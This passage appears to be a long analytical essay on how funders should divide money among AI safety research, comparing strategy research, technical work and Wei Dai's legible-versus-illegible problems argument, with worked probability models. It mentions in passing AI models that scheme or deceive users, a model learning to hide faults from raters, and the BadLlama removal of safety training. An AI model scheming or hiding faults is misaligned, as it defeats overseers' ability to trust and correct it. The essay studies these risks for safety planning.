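A shared funder can also cause many projects to fail together. Karnofsky wrote that many of his staff at Open Philanthropy belonged to the effective altruism movement and were friends with people who advised them or received grants. He accepted some risk of an intellectual bubble because he thought the organization would lose some of its best ideas if it excluded those people. His safeguards included disclosing such ties to decision-makers and seeking the best counter-arguments. These might catch a bad grant, but they are less likely to reveal an assumption that everyone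 involved shares. Krakovna's lottery would better guard against shared assumptions, provided the people who run the quality filter don't all think alike.

A more practical problem is that spreading funding widely can leave each project with too little money. In the 2025 survey, protecting AI systems through access controls scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability at $10 million. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such security work needs larger programmes lasting several years. Dividing the same money among ten such projects could leave all ten unfinished.

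Supporters of breadth can reply that a first grant need not settle how much a project will receive in total. The philosophers Penn and Bauer describe research support as changing over time, rather than as a single verdict on a project's worth. A funder could pay for cheap early tests in many areas and then concentrate on those that do well. This suits a detector that a small team can try out in a few months, but it works badly for data centre security, where a tenth of the money may not buy a tenth of the protection.

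### What a project still has to show

Under these more permissive rules, the team with the scheming detector no longer has to show that future AI will scheme. It has to state the assumptions its work depends on, such as that a scheming system would leave signs the detector could pick up, and well-informed people have to find those assumptions reasonable. By Krakovna's test, the work also has to add to what other teams cover. A detector for an unusual kind of AI system might qualify more easily than another version of a popular design.

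Peirce would have asked the team for a prediction that could prove wrong, such as how often its detector will catch models that a separate group has secretly trained to deceive. Karnofsky would look at the people as well as the plan. He wanted grants to rest on the judgment of someone who knew the subject deeply and had thought about the main objections.

He also recommended considering how much damage a project could do if it were misguided. This concern applies even to research on forecasting new abilities, the top-ranked area in the 2025 survey. One respondent feared that such research would also advance capabilities with harmful uses, which might cancel out the safety benefit. A funder can accept a 90 percent chance that such a project will achieve nothing, but the chance that it will make matters worse needs to be much lower.

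## The case for putting strategic work first

A funder who worries that a safety project might do harm has reason to find out which problems matter before paying anyone to solve them. Supporters of strategic work think this reason is strongest in a young field, where an early finding can redirect years of effort.

Garfinkel has noticed that people concerned with human survival tend to worry most about the threats that are hardest to analyse. Someone who first hears of such a threat might reasonably give it a 10 percent chance of leading to disaster by default. If research could settle the question, that person should expect a 90 percent chance that it would rule the threat out. A funder would want to know the answer before spending much on a remedy.

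### Five types of research

Rozendal and colleagues set out the argument at length in "A case for strategy research" (2019). They distinguish five types of research, and a funder considering the scheming detector could pay for any of them:

| Type | What it asks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Values | What should we aim for? | How much do the interests of future people count? |
| Strategy | How can we best achieve that aim? | Does scheming deserve more money than the risk of an AI-assisted coup? |
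| Tactics | How should we carry out the plan? | What would persuade developers to use the detector? |
| Informing | What is the world like? | How often do current models scheme? |
| Improvement | How can we do the other research better? | How far ahead can anyone forecast technology? |

Values, strategy and tactics run from the general to the specific. Strategy depends on answers about values, and tactics on answers about strategy. Informing and improvement research supply answers at all three levels.

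People who skip strategy research still act on a strategy, though they may never have examined it. One example is trying to persuade influential people of whatever seems important. In a new field such assumptions are often wrong, because nobody has thought about them much or tested them. Someone who approaches the wrong policymakers, or makes the case badly, can make a government less willing to take the danger seriously.

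Rozendal and his co-authors think strategy research is less likely to do this kind of damage, because its advice is general and there is usually time to correct a mistake before anyone acts on it. They concede that a published list of possible catastrophes could give ideas to malicious people. Strategists could also exaggerate how little anyone knows, so that careful people hold back while careless ones take the lead. That would be harmful in AI, where developers are unlikely to stop and wait for strategists to agree.

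The article also warned that dealing with policymakers before the strategy was clear could backfire. After a reader objected, Rozendal narrowed the warning to attempts to change what policymakers do. He agreed that watching a system from the inside can teach a lot at little risk.

### When strategy research is worth most

In the article's model, the total value of each level of research follows an S-shaped curve. Progress is slow at first, because researchers lack answers from the level above and nobody has sorted the field's problems into clear questions. It speeds up once those answers narrow the search and each good study suggests several more. It slows again when researchers have answered the big questions or found that they can't.

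The value of the next dollar depends on how much additional research would help. Rozendal and colleagues therefore recommend that people "do research at the highest level that is most sensitive to new information". In 2019 they thought this meant strategy. People in the field roughly agreed that they wanted to prevent human extinction and similar disasters, so more work on values would change little. But they disagreed about which dangers were largest, when AI would take off and whether civilisation could recover from a collapse. Until they knew more, much research on tactics would be aimed at the wrong questions.

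The recommendation covers only extra resources. Under it, some moral philosophers would keep working, and some money would go to tactics research and even to action, partly because trying things out can clear up strategic questions.

The model is hard to use without knowing where on the curve a field is. The article gives no formula, but on the standard logistic S-curve, the rate of progress is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of the eventual value that researchers have already gained. This product is 0.09 when p is 10 percent, 0.25 at 50 percent, and 0.09 again at 90 percent. Slow progress in strategy research could therefore mean that the field is about to speed up or that it is nearly finished.

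A commenter called Max leaned towards the second explanation. Max expected that many crucial considerations were still undiscovered, but thought researchers had already found almost all the ones this kind of work could reliably find. Max added that the authors could prove this wrong by producing valuable strategy research within a few years. They hoped to do so, but warned that foundational work can take time to yield benefits.

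The main exception that Rozendal and colleagues allow also concerns time. Strategic findings have to build on one another before anyone can use them, so a person who expects human-level AI soon may do better to act on today's best guess. In 2019 they were reluctant to assume it would come soon, because they were unsure about the date and hasty action can do lasting harm. The exception matters more now that DeepMind's safety researchers consider AGI plausible by 2030.

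### Untangling the questions

Carrick Flynn had already described work at the slow start of the curve in *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* (Flynn, 2017). He was the main recruiter at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's research centre at Oxford, and managed its AI strategy programme. He argued that the field was short of "disentanglement research", which is work on questions so poorly defined that nobody yet agrees on the concepts or methods for answering them.

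One of Flynn's examples is how open AI research should be. This question contains several others, such as what rivals gain from a published method, whether safety researchers need access to it, and whether secrecy makes governments more suspicious of each other. Once someone has separated these, an economist or a specialist in Chinese politics can make progress on one. Flynn expected their answers to lead to policy recommendations, which would give work to many more people in government and campaigning.

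He thought most policy work had to wait until then. He didn't know whether the field should support stricter intellectual property law for machine learning, a national AI laboratory, or strict liability for accidents. Guessing was risky because early choices are hard to undo. An arms race is easier to start than to stop, and a group that has just lobbied for a law will struggle to get the opposite one passed.

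Flynn considered skill at disentanglement research rare. He had tried it himself and failed, and he had watched people he thought much cleverer struggle with it. The only sign he knew of that someone would be good at it was that they had done it before. His advice to most people who wanted to help was to build skills and influence so they could act quickly when the direction became clear.

If Flynn was right about the skill, extra money may not produce much more strategy research, and a funder would do better to pay many people for short trials and keep the few who succeed. The post is now labelled "No longer endorsed", so it is better evidence of how the field looked in 2017 than of what Flynn believes today. But the confusion he described did not clear up quickly. According to a later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, the field still lacked clarity about its own research programmes.

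### Answers, or people who can find them

Flynn and Convergence both expected strategy research to produce answers that other people would use. In *AI Governance* (2020), Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls this usual view the product model, in which a funder pays for research to get a written answer to a specific question. The model suits a vaccine project, where everyone knows what the result should be. But Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the value of AI governance research comes instead from making researchers more competent, giving them the authority and contacts to advise powerful people, and training newcomers to the field. He calls this the field-building model.

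His reason is that detailed plans for distant events rarely work. He considered the international control of AI one of the most important problems in the field, yet he thought any plan written many years ahead was "almost guaranteed to fail". People who had tried to write one would still be better prepared to plan when they needed to.

Dafoe's main example is the history of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard see early that the world would have to control them. But the attempts at control in 1945 and 1946 depended on details no one could have foreseen in 1913, including espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe and the personalities of a few officials. The most serious plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, needed the technical brilliance of people such as Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves almost stopped it, and in Dafoe's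 judgment Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal, distorted it and argued for it badly. Experts could have helped only if they understood the subject, could adapt to events and had the trust of the people making the decisions.

On this account, strategic work has to be broad, and it has to continue alongside other work even after it produces answers. Dafoe thought the future might contain a few superintelligent agents, a large ecology of different AI systems, or AI that changes society much as electricity did. He wanted experts ready for all three. Rozendal and colleagues quote his advice to learn the research landscape rather than search for the single most important neglected problem.

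The 80 percent figure is a personal estimate with no data behind it. The field-building model also makes strategic work harder to judge, since a team whose conclusions prove useless can still say that it trained people. A funder could at least check whether those people went on to advise anyone. Dafoe also believed that the product model undervalues technical safety research, though by less, so his argument is only a modest reason to prefer strategic work.

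### Problems that alignment would leave

Much technical research aims at alignment, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, think many serious problems would arise even if AI were aligned. They expect AI that can replace human researchers to bring about a century of technological progress in less than ten years, and they think this progress would create the problems. They therefore reject the view, held by some people, that everything depends on alignment because humanity will lose control for good if it fails and superintelligent AI will solve the remaining problems if it succeeds.

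"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" includes a thought experiment in which the events of 1925 to 2025 happen ten times faster. The Manhattan Project begins in October 1926, and the bomb falls on Hiroshima three months later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, believed the Americans would have chosen a much riskier course if they had had to decide within 24 hours.

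MacAskill and Moorhouse call a development a "grand challenge" if how people handle it could change the expected value of the future by at least a thousandth of the gap between immediate extinction and the best outcome people could achieve together. Besides AI takeover, these challenges include new weapons, the concentration of power, ways to make one group's values permanent, the treatment of AI systems that may be conscious, and the ownership of resources in space.

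Better alignment could make some of these problems worse. A dictator today depends on soldiers and officials who might abandon him, but an automated army aligned with his commands would keep obeying him. Alignment also leaves open whose instructions an AI system should follow. If developers tell it to obey both the US Constitution and the president, someone has to decide in advance what it should do when the two conflict.

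The challenges also interact. Putting all development of advanced AI into a single project might reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but it would give whoever ran the project enormous power. Granting rights to AI systems might give them less reason to seize power, but could rule out some methods of aligning them. If those rights included a vote for each copy of a system, the systems that copied themselves fastest would soon control elections. A specialist who works on only one of these problems could easily make another worse, and strategic researchers are the most likely to notice.

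The paper is less useful for deciding how to divide a budget. A great many problems meet a threshold of one thousandth, and MacAskill and Moorhouse do not rank them by size. They do give priority to the most urgent, those that will arise or become impossible to fix before superintelligent AI can help. They also admit that their list leaves out technologies nobody has imagined, and that these might be the majority. For that reason they favour measures that improve decisions in general, such as AI forecasting tools and better access to AI for civil servants. Most of these measures are practical projects, although for the rights of AI systems they consider research the most important work to do now.

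Several of the problems they describe, including permanent bad values and competition that rewards recklessness, already appear in Dafoe's 2020 essay. This gives Max's suspicion some support. Strategic researchers seem to have spent part of the years since developing known considerations rather than finding new ones.

### Little feedback and perhaps too much chaos

Strategic researchers seldom learn whether they were right. Rozendal and colleagues admit that the value of a strategy project is hard to assess even after it ends, because nobody can easily trace later events back to it. A company can check its strategy against its profits, but an organisation trying to prevent a catastrophe has no comparable measure. Flynn thought good disentanglement was easy to recognise once done, much like a great novel, but readers can admire a clear and original picture of the future that later turns out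 to be false.

Weak feedback may also distort which subjects researchers choose. One reader of the Convergence article argued that donors find abstract research hard to evaluate and so reward arguments that are easy to follow, which leads the field to prepare for dangers that many people can understand. If so, research meant to find illegible problems will drift towards legible ones.

A different objection is that society may be too chaotic for this research to succeed. In one online exchange, a sceptic doubted that poor concepts were the main reason nobody can tell whether past work on AI safety and governance did more good than harm. The sceptic blamed the chaos of politics, and wondered whether removing the uncertainty would require running many simulations of societies like ours. A defender of better theory replied that everything looks chaotic until people understand it, and that the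 movements of the planets seemed arbitrary before Kepler found the laws behind them. The defender added that a good theory is the easiest way to build a simulation. The sceptic answered that some things really are chaotic, but agreed that it is unclear how much of the uncertainty comes from chaos.

Weather is a better comparison than the planets. Meteorologists know the physics well, yet they can't forecast a particular storm months ahead, because tiny differences in starting conditions grow too quickly. They can still say which season brings storms. Strategic research may have similar limits. It could plausibly show that races between developers tend to weaken safety, but not whether a particular grant or law will start one. Dafoe's approach suits these limits better than Flynn's, since experts who can adapt are useful even when their forecasts fail.

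### Will research finish in time?

In *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, Dickens (2025) accepts that serious problems would remain after alignment is solved, but he expects ordinary research to fail on them if transformative AI arrives within a decade. His incomplete list of eight includes AI welfare, mass unemployment, malevolent actors and moral error. He compares them to philosophical questions that have seen little progress in 300 years, and he thinks a mistake on even one could be catastrophic.

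This argument depends heavily on the number of problems. If researchers had an independent 90 percent chance of solving each of the eight, they would have about a 43 percent chance of solving them all. With a 50 percent chance on each, that would fall to 0.4 percent. MacAskill and Moorhouse would dispute that the chances are independent, because they expect success on one challenge to help with others. For example, a society that learns to reason better together should make fewer mistakes on all of them.

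Dickens considers four alternatives to direct research. People could study which approach would help with all the problems at once, as his essay does, but he expects such studies to quickly become less useful because someone eventually has to choose a plan. They could pause the development of frontier AI, or build human-level AI, use it to work on the problems, and stop before superintelligence. Finally, they could try to steer superintelligent AI towards solving the problems itself.

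He doubts that the plans relying on AI would work, because AI will probably be better at AI research than at philosophy, and the explosion in capabilities would come before the philosophical answers. Developers also can't easily train a system to do excellent philosophy when experts can't agree on whether Kant was better than Hume. Even a system that found the right answers might not act on them, just as factory farming continues although almost all moral philosophers agree that it is wrong.

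On balance, he prefers a pause. He argues that AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the other problems. He has doubts about a pause too, because it may be unachievable, and most people care so little about issues like AI welfare that they might not use the extra time well.

The EA Forum commenter calebp replied that human-level AI should be able to solve any problem people can. Stopping at that level would also help with alignment, because researchers would have much stronger evidence that they could control human-level systems than superintelligent ones. But calebp agreed that the community had many researchers and too few people doing other things.

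When *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* appeared on the forum LessWrong, one reader called most of the problems perfectly soluble and considered getting AI systems to value animal welfare more of a governance issue. Another thought that a superintelligence with the right values would probably solve them. Dickens replied that people use "alignment" to mean either that an AI system works out what is ethical and does it, or that it does what people want. He believed almost everyone was working on the second, which would leave the ethical problems unsolved. MacAskill and Moorhouse's example of a dictator whose army does exactly what he wants shows why the difference matters.

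Dickens's argument counts against long research agendas on each separate problem more than against strategic work in general. His own essay is strategic work that ends by recommending an action. Tax Geek, a researcher who studies how AI might concentrate wealth and power, agreed with much of the essay and also wanted a global pause, but had no idea how one person could help achieve it. Tax Geek did know of some steps that might reduce the concentration of power, and thought research on them was most likely to matter if the researchers worked out early who should act and whether those people could.

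## The case for putting technical work first

A team that builds a scheming detector can find out within weeks how often the detector fails, whereas strategic researchers rarely get a comparable measure of their work. If the team tests the detector on 200 conversations in which a model is deceiving the user, and it catches 180, its success rate on conversations of that kind is probably between about 86 and 94 percent. A rival laboratory can repeat the test.

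Mathematical proofs give a different kind of feedback because anyone with the training can check each step. A proven result stays true whatever happens in politics or business, but it applies to a real AI system only if the system fits the proof's assumptions. For example, a theorem about a single unified agent may not apply to an AI system built from many modules.

### Tools for several possible futures

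Buck Shlegeris, who works on AI safety at Redwood Research, has argued for developing methods that he expects to be insufficient, such as transparency techniques, which try to show what a neural network is doing internally. He thinks these techniques would, at best, give the clearest explanation a person could understand. Some of the network's concepts may be too complicated or alien to understand, and developers who insisted on understanding everything would end up with much weaker systems. He doubted that even a combination of all the techniques proposed so far would reliably align a superintelligence.

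He still wanted people to work out the practical details, because the techniques could help in several futures. Developers may only need to align systems slightly more capable than people, which could then take over the alignment research. Specialised AI may transform society before general AI does. The concepts inside neural networks may be easier to understand than he feared. Even if someone invents a much better approach, it may well need transparency tools, and teams will have gained practice running large machine learning projects.

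A better approach could also make the tools obsolete, as deep learning did to much of the earlier research on computer vision and language. Shlegeris complained that researchers often don't distinguish clearly between methods that will help and methods that could solve alignment on their own. One reader said that marginal work on insufficient methods would never resolve the main difficulty, and asked what steady progress towards better ideas would look like. Shlegeris thought the field needed both applied and theoretical work, and that he could contribute more by scaling up applied research while colleagues worked on theory.

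Technical work can also reduce the extra cost or lost performance of making a system safe, which researchers call the alignment tax. The tax ranges from zero, where a company has no commercial reason to prefer the unsafe version, to 100 percent, where nobody knows how to build a safe one. Each reduction makes it easier to persuade companies to use the safe version, whichever company is ahead and whatever governments decide.

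### Problems that enough research could solve

Garfinkel compared alignment with dangers that arise from the structure of society, such as international instability or a bad situation that nobody can escape. He thought these dangers matter more, relative to alignment, the more gradually AI improves. But he thought alignment was probably more tractable, because some amount of research would solve it, even if that amount is very large. Avoiding some of the structural dangers might require international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and perhaps no amount of research could produce them.

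Working on the less likely danger can be justified if the same money would reduce the risk of catastrophe by more. Suppose alignment failure has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and a research programme could halve that chance, a reduction of 5 percentage points. If structural problems have a 30 percent chance of causing one, but spending the same money on them would cut that chance by only a twentieth, the reduction would be 1.5 points.

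Garfinkel thought it was at least plausible that researchers should focus on sudden-takeover scenarios even if those are unlikely, though the idea made him uncomfortable. He didn't estimate how much research alignment needs, and it could need more than anyone will finish in time. He was more confident that people should study how tractable each danger is, which is strategic work.

### Strategy needs technical facts

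Strategic researchers can't settle many of their own questions without experiments. For instance, whether a government should allow companies to publish powerful models depends partly on whether the safeguards survive once anyone can modify the model. In one such experiment, BadLlama, researchers stripped the safety training from a model that Meta had released openly. A reader of Andrew Critch's essay *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024) said they cited BadLlama at least once a week.

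The same reader valued tests of dangerous capabilities because many powerful people still misunderstood the technology. Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral, had claimed that developers of this kind of software "always control what's going to happen". An experiment can show a policymaker that this is false. But someone still has to decide which experiments would change a policy, so the argument favours technical work that answers a strategist's question over technical work in general.

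### When technical work is worth more

In his post on AI scenarios for CLR, Tobias Baumann worked out how the value of technical work changes with one's expectations about AI.

| Scenario | Value of technical work | Baumann's reason |
|---|---|---|
| People lose control of AI by default | Higher | Solving the control problem would shape the far future, while spreading good values would achieve little if human values stopped mattering |
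| AI goes quickly from human level to superintelligence | Higher | Loss of control is more likely, and people soon have no chance to use non-technical measures |
| AI arrives very soon | Higher | Few other people will have done the research |
| AI resembles an economy of many systems | Lower | There is no single agent to control, and gradual change is hard to steer, as industrialisation was |
| Economy-like AI comes first and a single agent later | Lower | The earlier systems, far more intelligent than people, will shape the later one |
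| AI arrives late or improves slowly | Lower | Customers, regulators or a sudden public shock will make others invest in safety |
| People greatly enhance human intelligence first | Lower | The enhanced minds can work on safety more effectively |
| Nobody can tell what form AI will take | Lower | Researchers cannot identify which technical measures would work |

Baumann made two exceptions to the argument that others will do the work. Industry may neglect particular questions, including the one that interests him, how to prevent AI from causing extreme suffering. And safety methods that companies develop for ordinary products may stop working once AI passes a certain level of capability.

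He leaned towards expecting slow progress, a fairly long wait and AI that resembles an economy, so he was mildly sceptical of technical work on the control problem. He still considered it viable because he might be wrong about the future and because technical papers encourage other AI researchers to take safety seriously. He also thought a movement should pursue several approaches even if each person in it picks one.

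In Baumann's analysis, technical work is more valuable when we have a clearer picture of future AI and less time before it arrives. Someone who shares the DeepMind team's expectations about scaling and early AGI has a clearer picture and less time than Baumann expected, so his analysis gives them a stronger case for technical work. But a funder should not count research that AI companies will pay for themselves, and they may pay for a lot of it when a problem makes their products fail.

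### How safer AI can mean more danger

The argument so far assumes that solving a safety problem makes people safer. Critch denies that any technical advance does this by itself, because the effect depends on who receives the idea and what they do with it. An AI system that faithfully obeys its user will also help that user build a dangerous one. Companies use better control over AI almost at once to ship products faster, so safety research usually brings powerful AI closer. Critch doesn't think this is always bad, since a delay could leave a huge stock of computing power for a later AI system to exploit suddenly.

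One reader replied that obedience can still be worth working on. If an AI system that pursues a badly specified goal is much more dangerous than one that obeys the wrong people, greater obedience helps on balance, even if AI arrives sooner. The reader thereby concedes Critch's main point, because the researcher needs a view about society to judge a technical project.

Partial success at alignment may be especially risky, a problem David Krueger calls the "ditch of danger" in *Sociotechnical AI safety*. Nobody has much reason to deploy a badly aligned system, because it isn't useful. As alignment improves, the system becomes useful before it becomes trustworthy, and companies then have a strong incentive to deploy it.

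*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, finds a similar effect in a mathematical model of two states racing to gain an advantage from a new technology. In each period, a state can deploy a version of the technology or wait and learn more. A more capable version is more likely to win but also more likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. Making a version safer reduces the risk directly, but it also makes a state more willing to deploy it. This second effect, called risk compensation, can partly or completely cancel the first.

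Above a certain level of safety, further improvements always reduce the total risk. Stafford and colleagues add, in a preliminary draft from 2022, that this level is lower when the states are more hostile. Bitter rivals are willing to deploy dangerous AI anyway, so making it safer does less to encourage them to deploy it. The model covers only states, and companies may behave differently.

### Wei Dai's argument

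Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, applied this kind of reasoning to the choice of research problems in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, which he posted in November 2025. His argument has three premises:

- Company leaders and policymakers are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a legible problem remains unsolved.
- Solving a legible problem therefore brings deployment forward.
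- Illegible problems do not hold up deployment, so an earlier date leaves less time to solve them.

Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has little value for preventing an existential catastrophe and may do harm. He thought the most useful work was making illegible problems legible, which he considered almost as good as solving them. He preferred this to working on an illegible problem directly, because a problem that leaders can't see is hard to solve and companies may never adopt the solution.

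When readers asked for examples, Dai gave two legible problems: a model that expresses a wish to cause human extinction and one that helps terrorists on demand. He said companies would probably hold back either model. He hesitated to name illegible problems because he thought most readers would not understand them or would dismiss them, but five days later he published a list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*. It includes the dangers that power granted by AI will corrupt people's values and that AI systems will manipulate people without anyone intending it.

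One critic distrusted this kind of argument, which opposes a plainly good improvement because other people will respond badly to it. Dai answered that someone could use the same reasoning to defend research on making AI more powerful, since a more powerful system also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it.

### Would companies wait?

Another critic doubted the first premise, calling it the "halt assumption". Unsolved alignment problems were already visible in 2025, and development continued. The Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler". Dai's defenders could reply that an offensive chatbot is a poor test because its failures were not yet catastrophic.

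Competition gives a stronger reason for doubt. One commenter expected companies to deploy a system even after a clear demonstration that it had a 20 percent chance of catastrophic safety problems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes how this could happen when two teams both understand the alignment problem but still move resources away from safety to beat each other.

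*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some experimental evidence about what makes people take such risks. Players in a race game chose between safe and unsafe development at different levels of risk, and the paper reports that falling behind led them to make unsafe choices. Players in a game have much less at stake than an AI company, but the result fits the worry that a lagging developer will ignore a danger it can see.

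A formal promise to wait may not be reliable either. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy required safeguards for certain capabilities and called for a pause if they were missing. Karnofsky acknowledged that people could easily take this as a commitment to stop even if competitors did not. But he also said the company could not realistically have met the safeguard requirements for the highest levels in time.

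*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. The firms can race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. If real companies behaved this way, safety work that made a disaster less likely could prolong a race that they would otherwise have stopped out of fear.

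An invented example can show how much depends on the first premise. Suppose a system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and research could lower it to 4 percent. If the company would have deployed the system anyway, the research removes 16 percentage points of risk. If the company would otherwise have waited, the research adds 4 points. With q as the chance that the company would have waited, the expected change in percentage points is:

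change in risk = 4q − 16(1 − q)

The research does more good than harm unless q is above 80 percent. If Dai's illegible problems add another 10 points of risk that nobody takes into account, deployment after the research carries a risk of 14 percent, and the research does more harm than good if q is above about 53 percent. These hidden dangers strengthen his argument, but it still requires companies to be more likely than not to wait. The calculation also favors his argument by assuming that waiting removes the danger completely, when a delay helps only if people use the time.

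Dai responded by narrowing the claim. He wrote that where a visible problem would not stop deployment, readers could replace "legible" with "actually likely to gate deployment". This keeps the argument valid but makes its conclusion apply to much less research. One commenter pointed out that few safety researchers work on Dai's examples of problems that would gate deployment. Most are trying to solve or document dangers, such as scheming, that companies would not delay deployment to fix.

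Dai wrote his post because he felt uneasy when he heard that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter replied that Carlsmith would be working on the model spec, a document that describes how the company's AI should behave, and that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a system because of a mediocre spec. Without Carlsmith, the commenter argued, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon, but with a worse spec. The commenter has the better argument on this point, unless Dai can show that a bad spec would delay a release.

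### What happens to the hidden problems

Even if companies wait, solving visible problems may help researchers solve hidden ones. Dai discussed an argument from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. Making current models behave well is a visible problem, but solving it may teach researchers what they need to know to align systems too capable for people to supervise directly. Dai questioned how much the second problem depends on the first. He also wondered whether researchers could find even less visible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

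By contrast, another commenter believed that progress on visible problems often makes the hidden ones worse. The commenter's main example was the same training method. A model that learns to please its raters may also learn to hide faults from them, so a project can do harm even if it doesn't change the deployment date.

One advantage of working on legible problems is that researchers can test their solutions. The commenter who defended Carlsmith's work thought the best time for safety research may be just before AI becomes dangerous, when experiments can reproduce the threat in a small model. By then the problem will probably be legible, so by Dai's logic researchers should be leaving it. But Dai assumed that legible and illegible problems are equally tractable, which is probably wrong.

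Some hidden problems may not need solving before deployment. One reader thought most of the philosophical ones could wait if the first AGI allowed people to correct it, but warned that public pressure might make its controllers replace right answers with wrong ones. In a later exchange, Dai added that the first AGI might reason badly about questions with no quick feedback, and that people could not start over with a better one. The other person in the exchange still saw a decent chance that a future society would handle such questions better than people can today.

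### Choosing a problem

Under Dai's argument, the scheming detector looks better than a cure for scheming. Finding a deceptive model gives leaders a reason to wait, and a cure could remove that reason while other dangers remain. In the later exchange, Dai wrote that gathering evidence of scheming seemed unambiguously good, but he suspected that solving scheming might do net harm and didn't want to work on it himself. The other person thought a cure was clearly worthwhile, because companies probably wouldn't pause for scheming and replacing deceptive models with honest ones would achieve more than a temporary pause. A funder who doubts that companies will wait should pay for both.

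A commenter on Dai's post described another way to choose, from a 2023 talk in which Shlegeris asked how technical research done now could later improve AI companies' alignment plans. The commenter took this to mean, in Dai's terms, looking for problems that companies don't yet see but will recognise by the time they deploy very powerful AI, so that a solution is ready when they want it. This works only if the danger becomes obvious in time, which Dai doubts for many philosophical problems.

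He also warned that a good project can turn harmful when its problem becomes legible, and he wanted organisations to be ready to change direction, which is hard once people's salaries depend on the research. A funder could set a date in advance to review whether companies have started to treat the problem as a reason to delay. But legibility usually grows gradually, and one reader noted that trying to solve a half-understood problem can help other people see it.

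Work that makes a problem visible can also fail. A reader of *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* had lost faith in explaining dangers to decision-makers, expecting markets and governments to adopt only the parts of alignment research that served them. Dai, who wrote it, was close to despair about making every problem on his list understood, and hoped that future AI advisers might help. He suggested that it might be more effective to convince leaders that there are probably serious problems they cannot see, so that they would stop treating a list of solved problems as permission to deploy.

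## When the arithmetic favours spreading, concentrating or studying the question first

A funder who suspects there are dangers nobody has noticed still has to divide a budget among the ones people can name. Suppose the funder has $10 million and two candidate problems. Problem A is that a single powerful AI system will scheme against its developers. Problem B is that many AI systems, each harmless alone, will cause a disaster together. The funder believes that exactly one is real, and gives A a 60 percent chance and B 40 percent. If the whole $10 million goes to the real problem, researchers have a 50 percent chance of solving it. Money spent on the other problem achieves nothing.

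The funder could put everything on A, split the money, or pay someone to find out which problem is real. The best choice depends on the odds and on how much each extra dollar of research helps.

### How research pays off

In the simplest case, the chance of success rises in proportion to spending, so each million spent on the real problem adds 5 percentage points. Putting all $10 million on A gives a 30 percent chance of success, because A has a 60 percent chance of being real and the research would then work half the time. An even split puts $5 million on the real problem whichever it is, which gives a 25 percent chance. Each million adds 3 points on average if spent on A and 2 if spent on B, however much the funder has already given. The funder therefore does best by putting everything on A, and would even if the odds were 51 to 49.

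Spreading makes sense when returns diminish. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of spending on a problem adds the same benefit. Let p be the chance that a problem is real, V the value of solving it and x the money it receives. The funder wants to make this sum as large as possible without exceeding the budget:

p₁V₁ log(x₁) + p₂V₂ log(x₂) + p₃V₃ log(x₃) + …

An extra dollar adds pV/x to the sum. If this figure is higher for one problem than for another, the funder can do better by moving money to it. At the best allocation the figure is therefore the same for every problem, which means that each problem's share of the budget is proportional to its pV:

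x₁ = budget × p₁V₁ ÷ (p₁V₁ + p₂V₂ + p₃V₃ + …)

A funder with $10 million would give $5 million, $3 million and $2 million to three problems with pV of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The formula applies to total spending by all donors. If other donors already give $5 million to the top problem, the total is $15 million and that problem should get half, or $7.5 million. The funder should then add only $2.5 million to it and divide the remaining $7.5 million between the other two.

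A funding threshold reverses this advice. If each of the three problems needs $6 million before research on it achieves anything, the 5-3-2 split achieves nothing on any of them. The funder should give the top problem its $6 million. The remaining $4 million is useless here unless another donor adds to it.

### Problems of unknown difficulty

Owen Cotton-Barratt's *Prioritising under uncertainty* (2014) gives simple models for problems whose difficulty nobody knows. The Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* explains the reasoning with examples such as building an economical fusion reactor, where people can't guess the cost even to within a factor of ten.

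The model assumes that each problem has a hidden threshold. Spending that much solves it, and spending less achieves nothing. If L is the lowest plausible cost and H the highest, and the true cost is equally likely to lie anywhere between them on a logarithmic scale, then spending z gives:

chance of success = log(z/L) ÷ log(H/L)

Each doubling of z now adds the same amount to the chance of success. The returns are logarithmic because the funder doesn't know where the threshold is, even though the research succeeds all at once.

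In the example, suppose that solving the real problem could cost anything from $1 million to $100 million. On a logarithmic scale $10 million is halfway between them, so it still gives a 50 percent chance. But $5 million now gives about 35 percent, where it gave 25 percent before. The chances of overall success are:

| Returns to research | All on A | $6 million on A, $4 million on B | Even split |
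|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 30% | 35.4% | 34.9% |
| Proportional to spending | 30% | 26% | 25% |
| 50% chance with $6 million or more, otherwise none | 30% | 30% | 0% |

A funder should concentrate its money if it knows that a programme needs $6 million, but should usually spread it if it has no idea of the cost. With logarithmic returns, an even split does almost as well as the best one, so the funder can get the odds of A somewhat wrong without losing much.

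The funder also learns from failure. If $10 million goes to the real problem and doesn't solve it, solving it must cost more than $10 million, and the chance that the next $10 million succeeds rises from 15 percent to 30 percent. This assumes that the problem has a solution. In a reply to a reader, the model's author accepted that people should multiply the result by the chance that a solution exists. Repeated failure may well be a reason to lower that chance.

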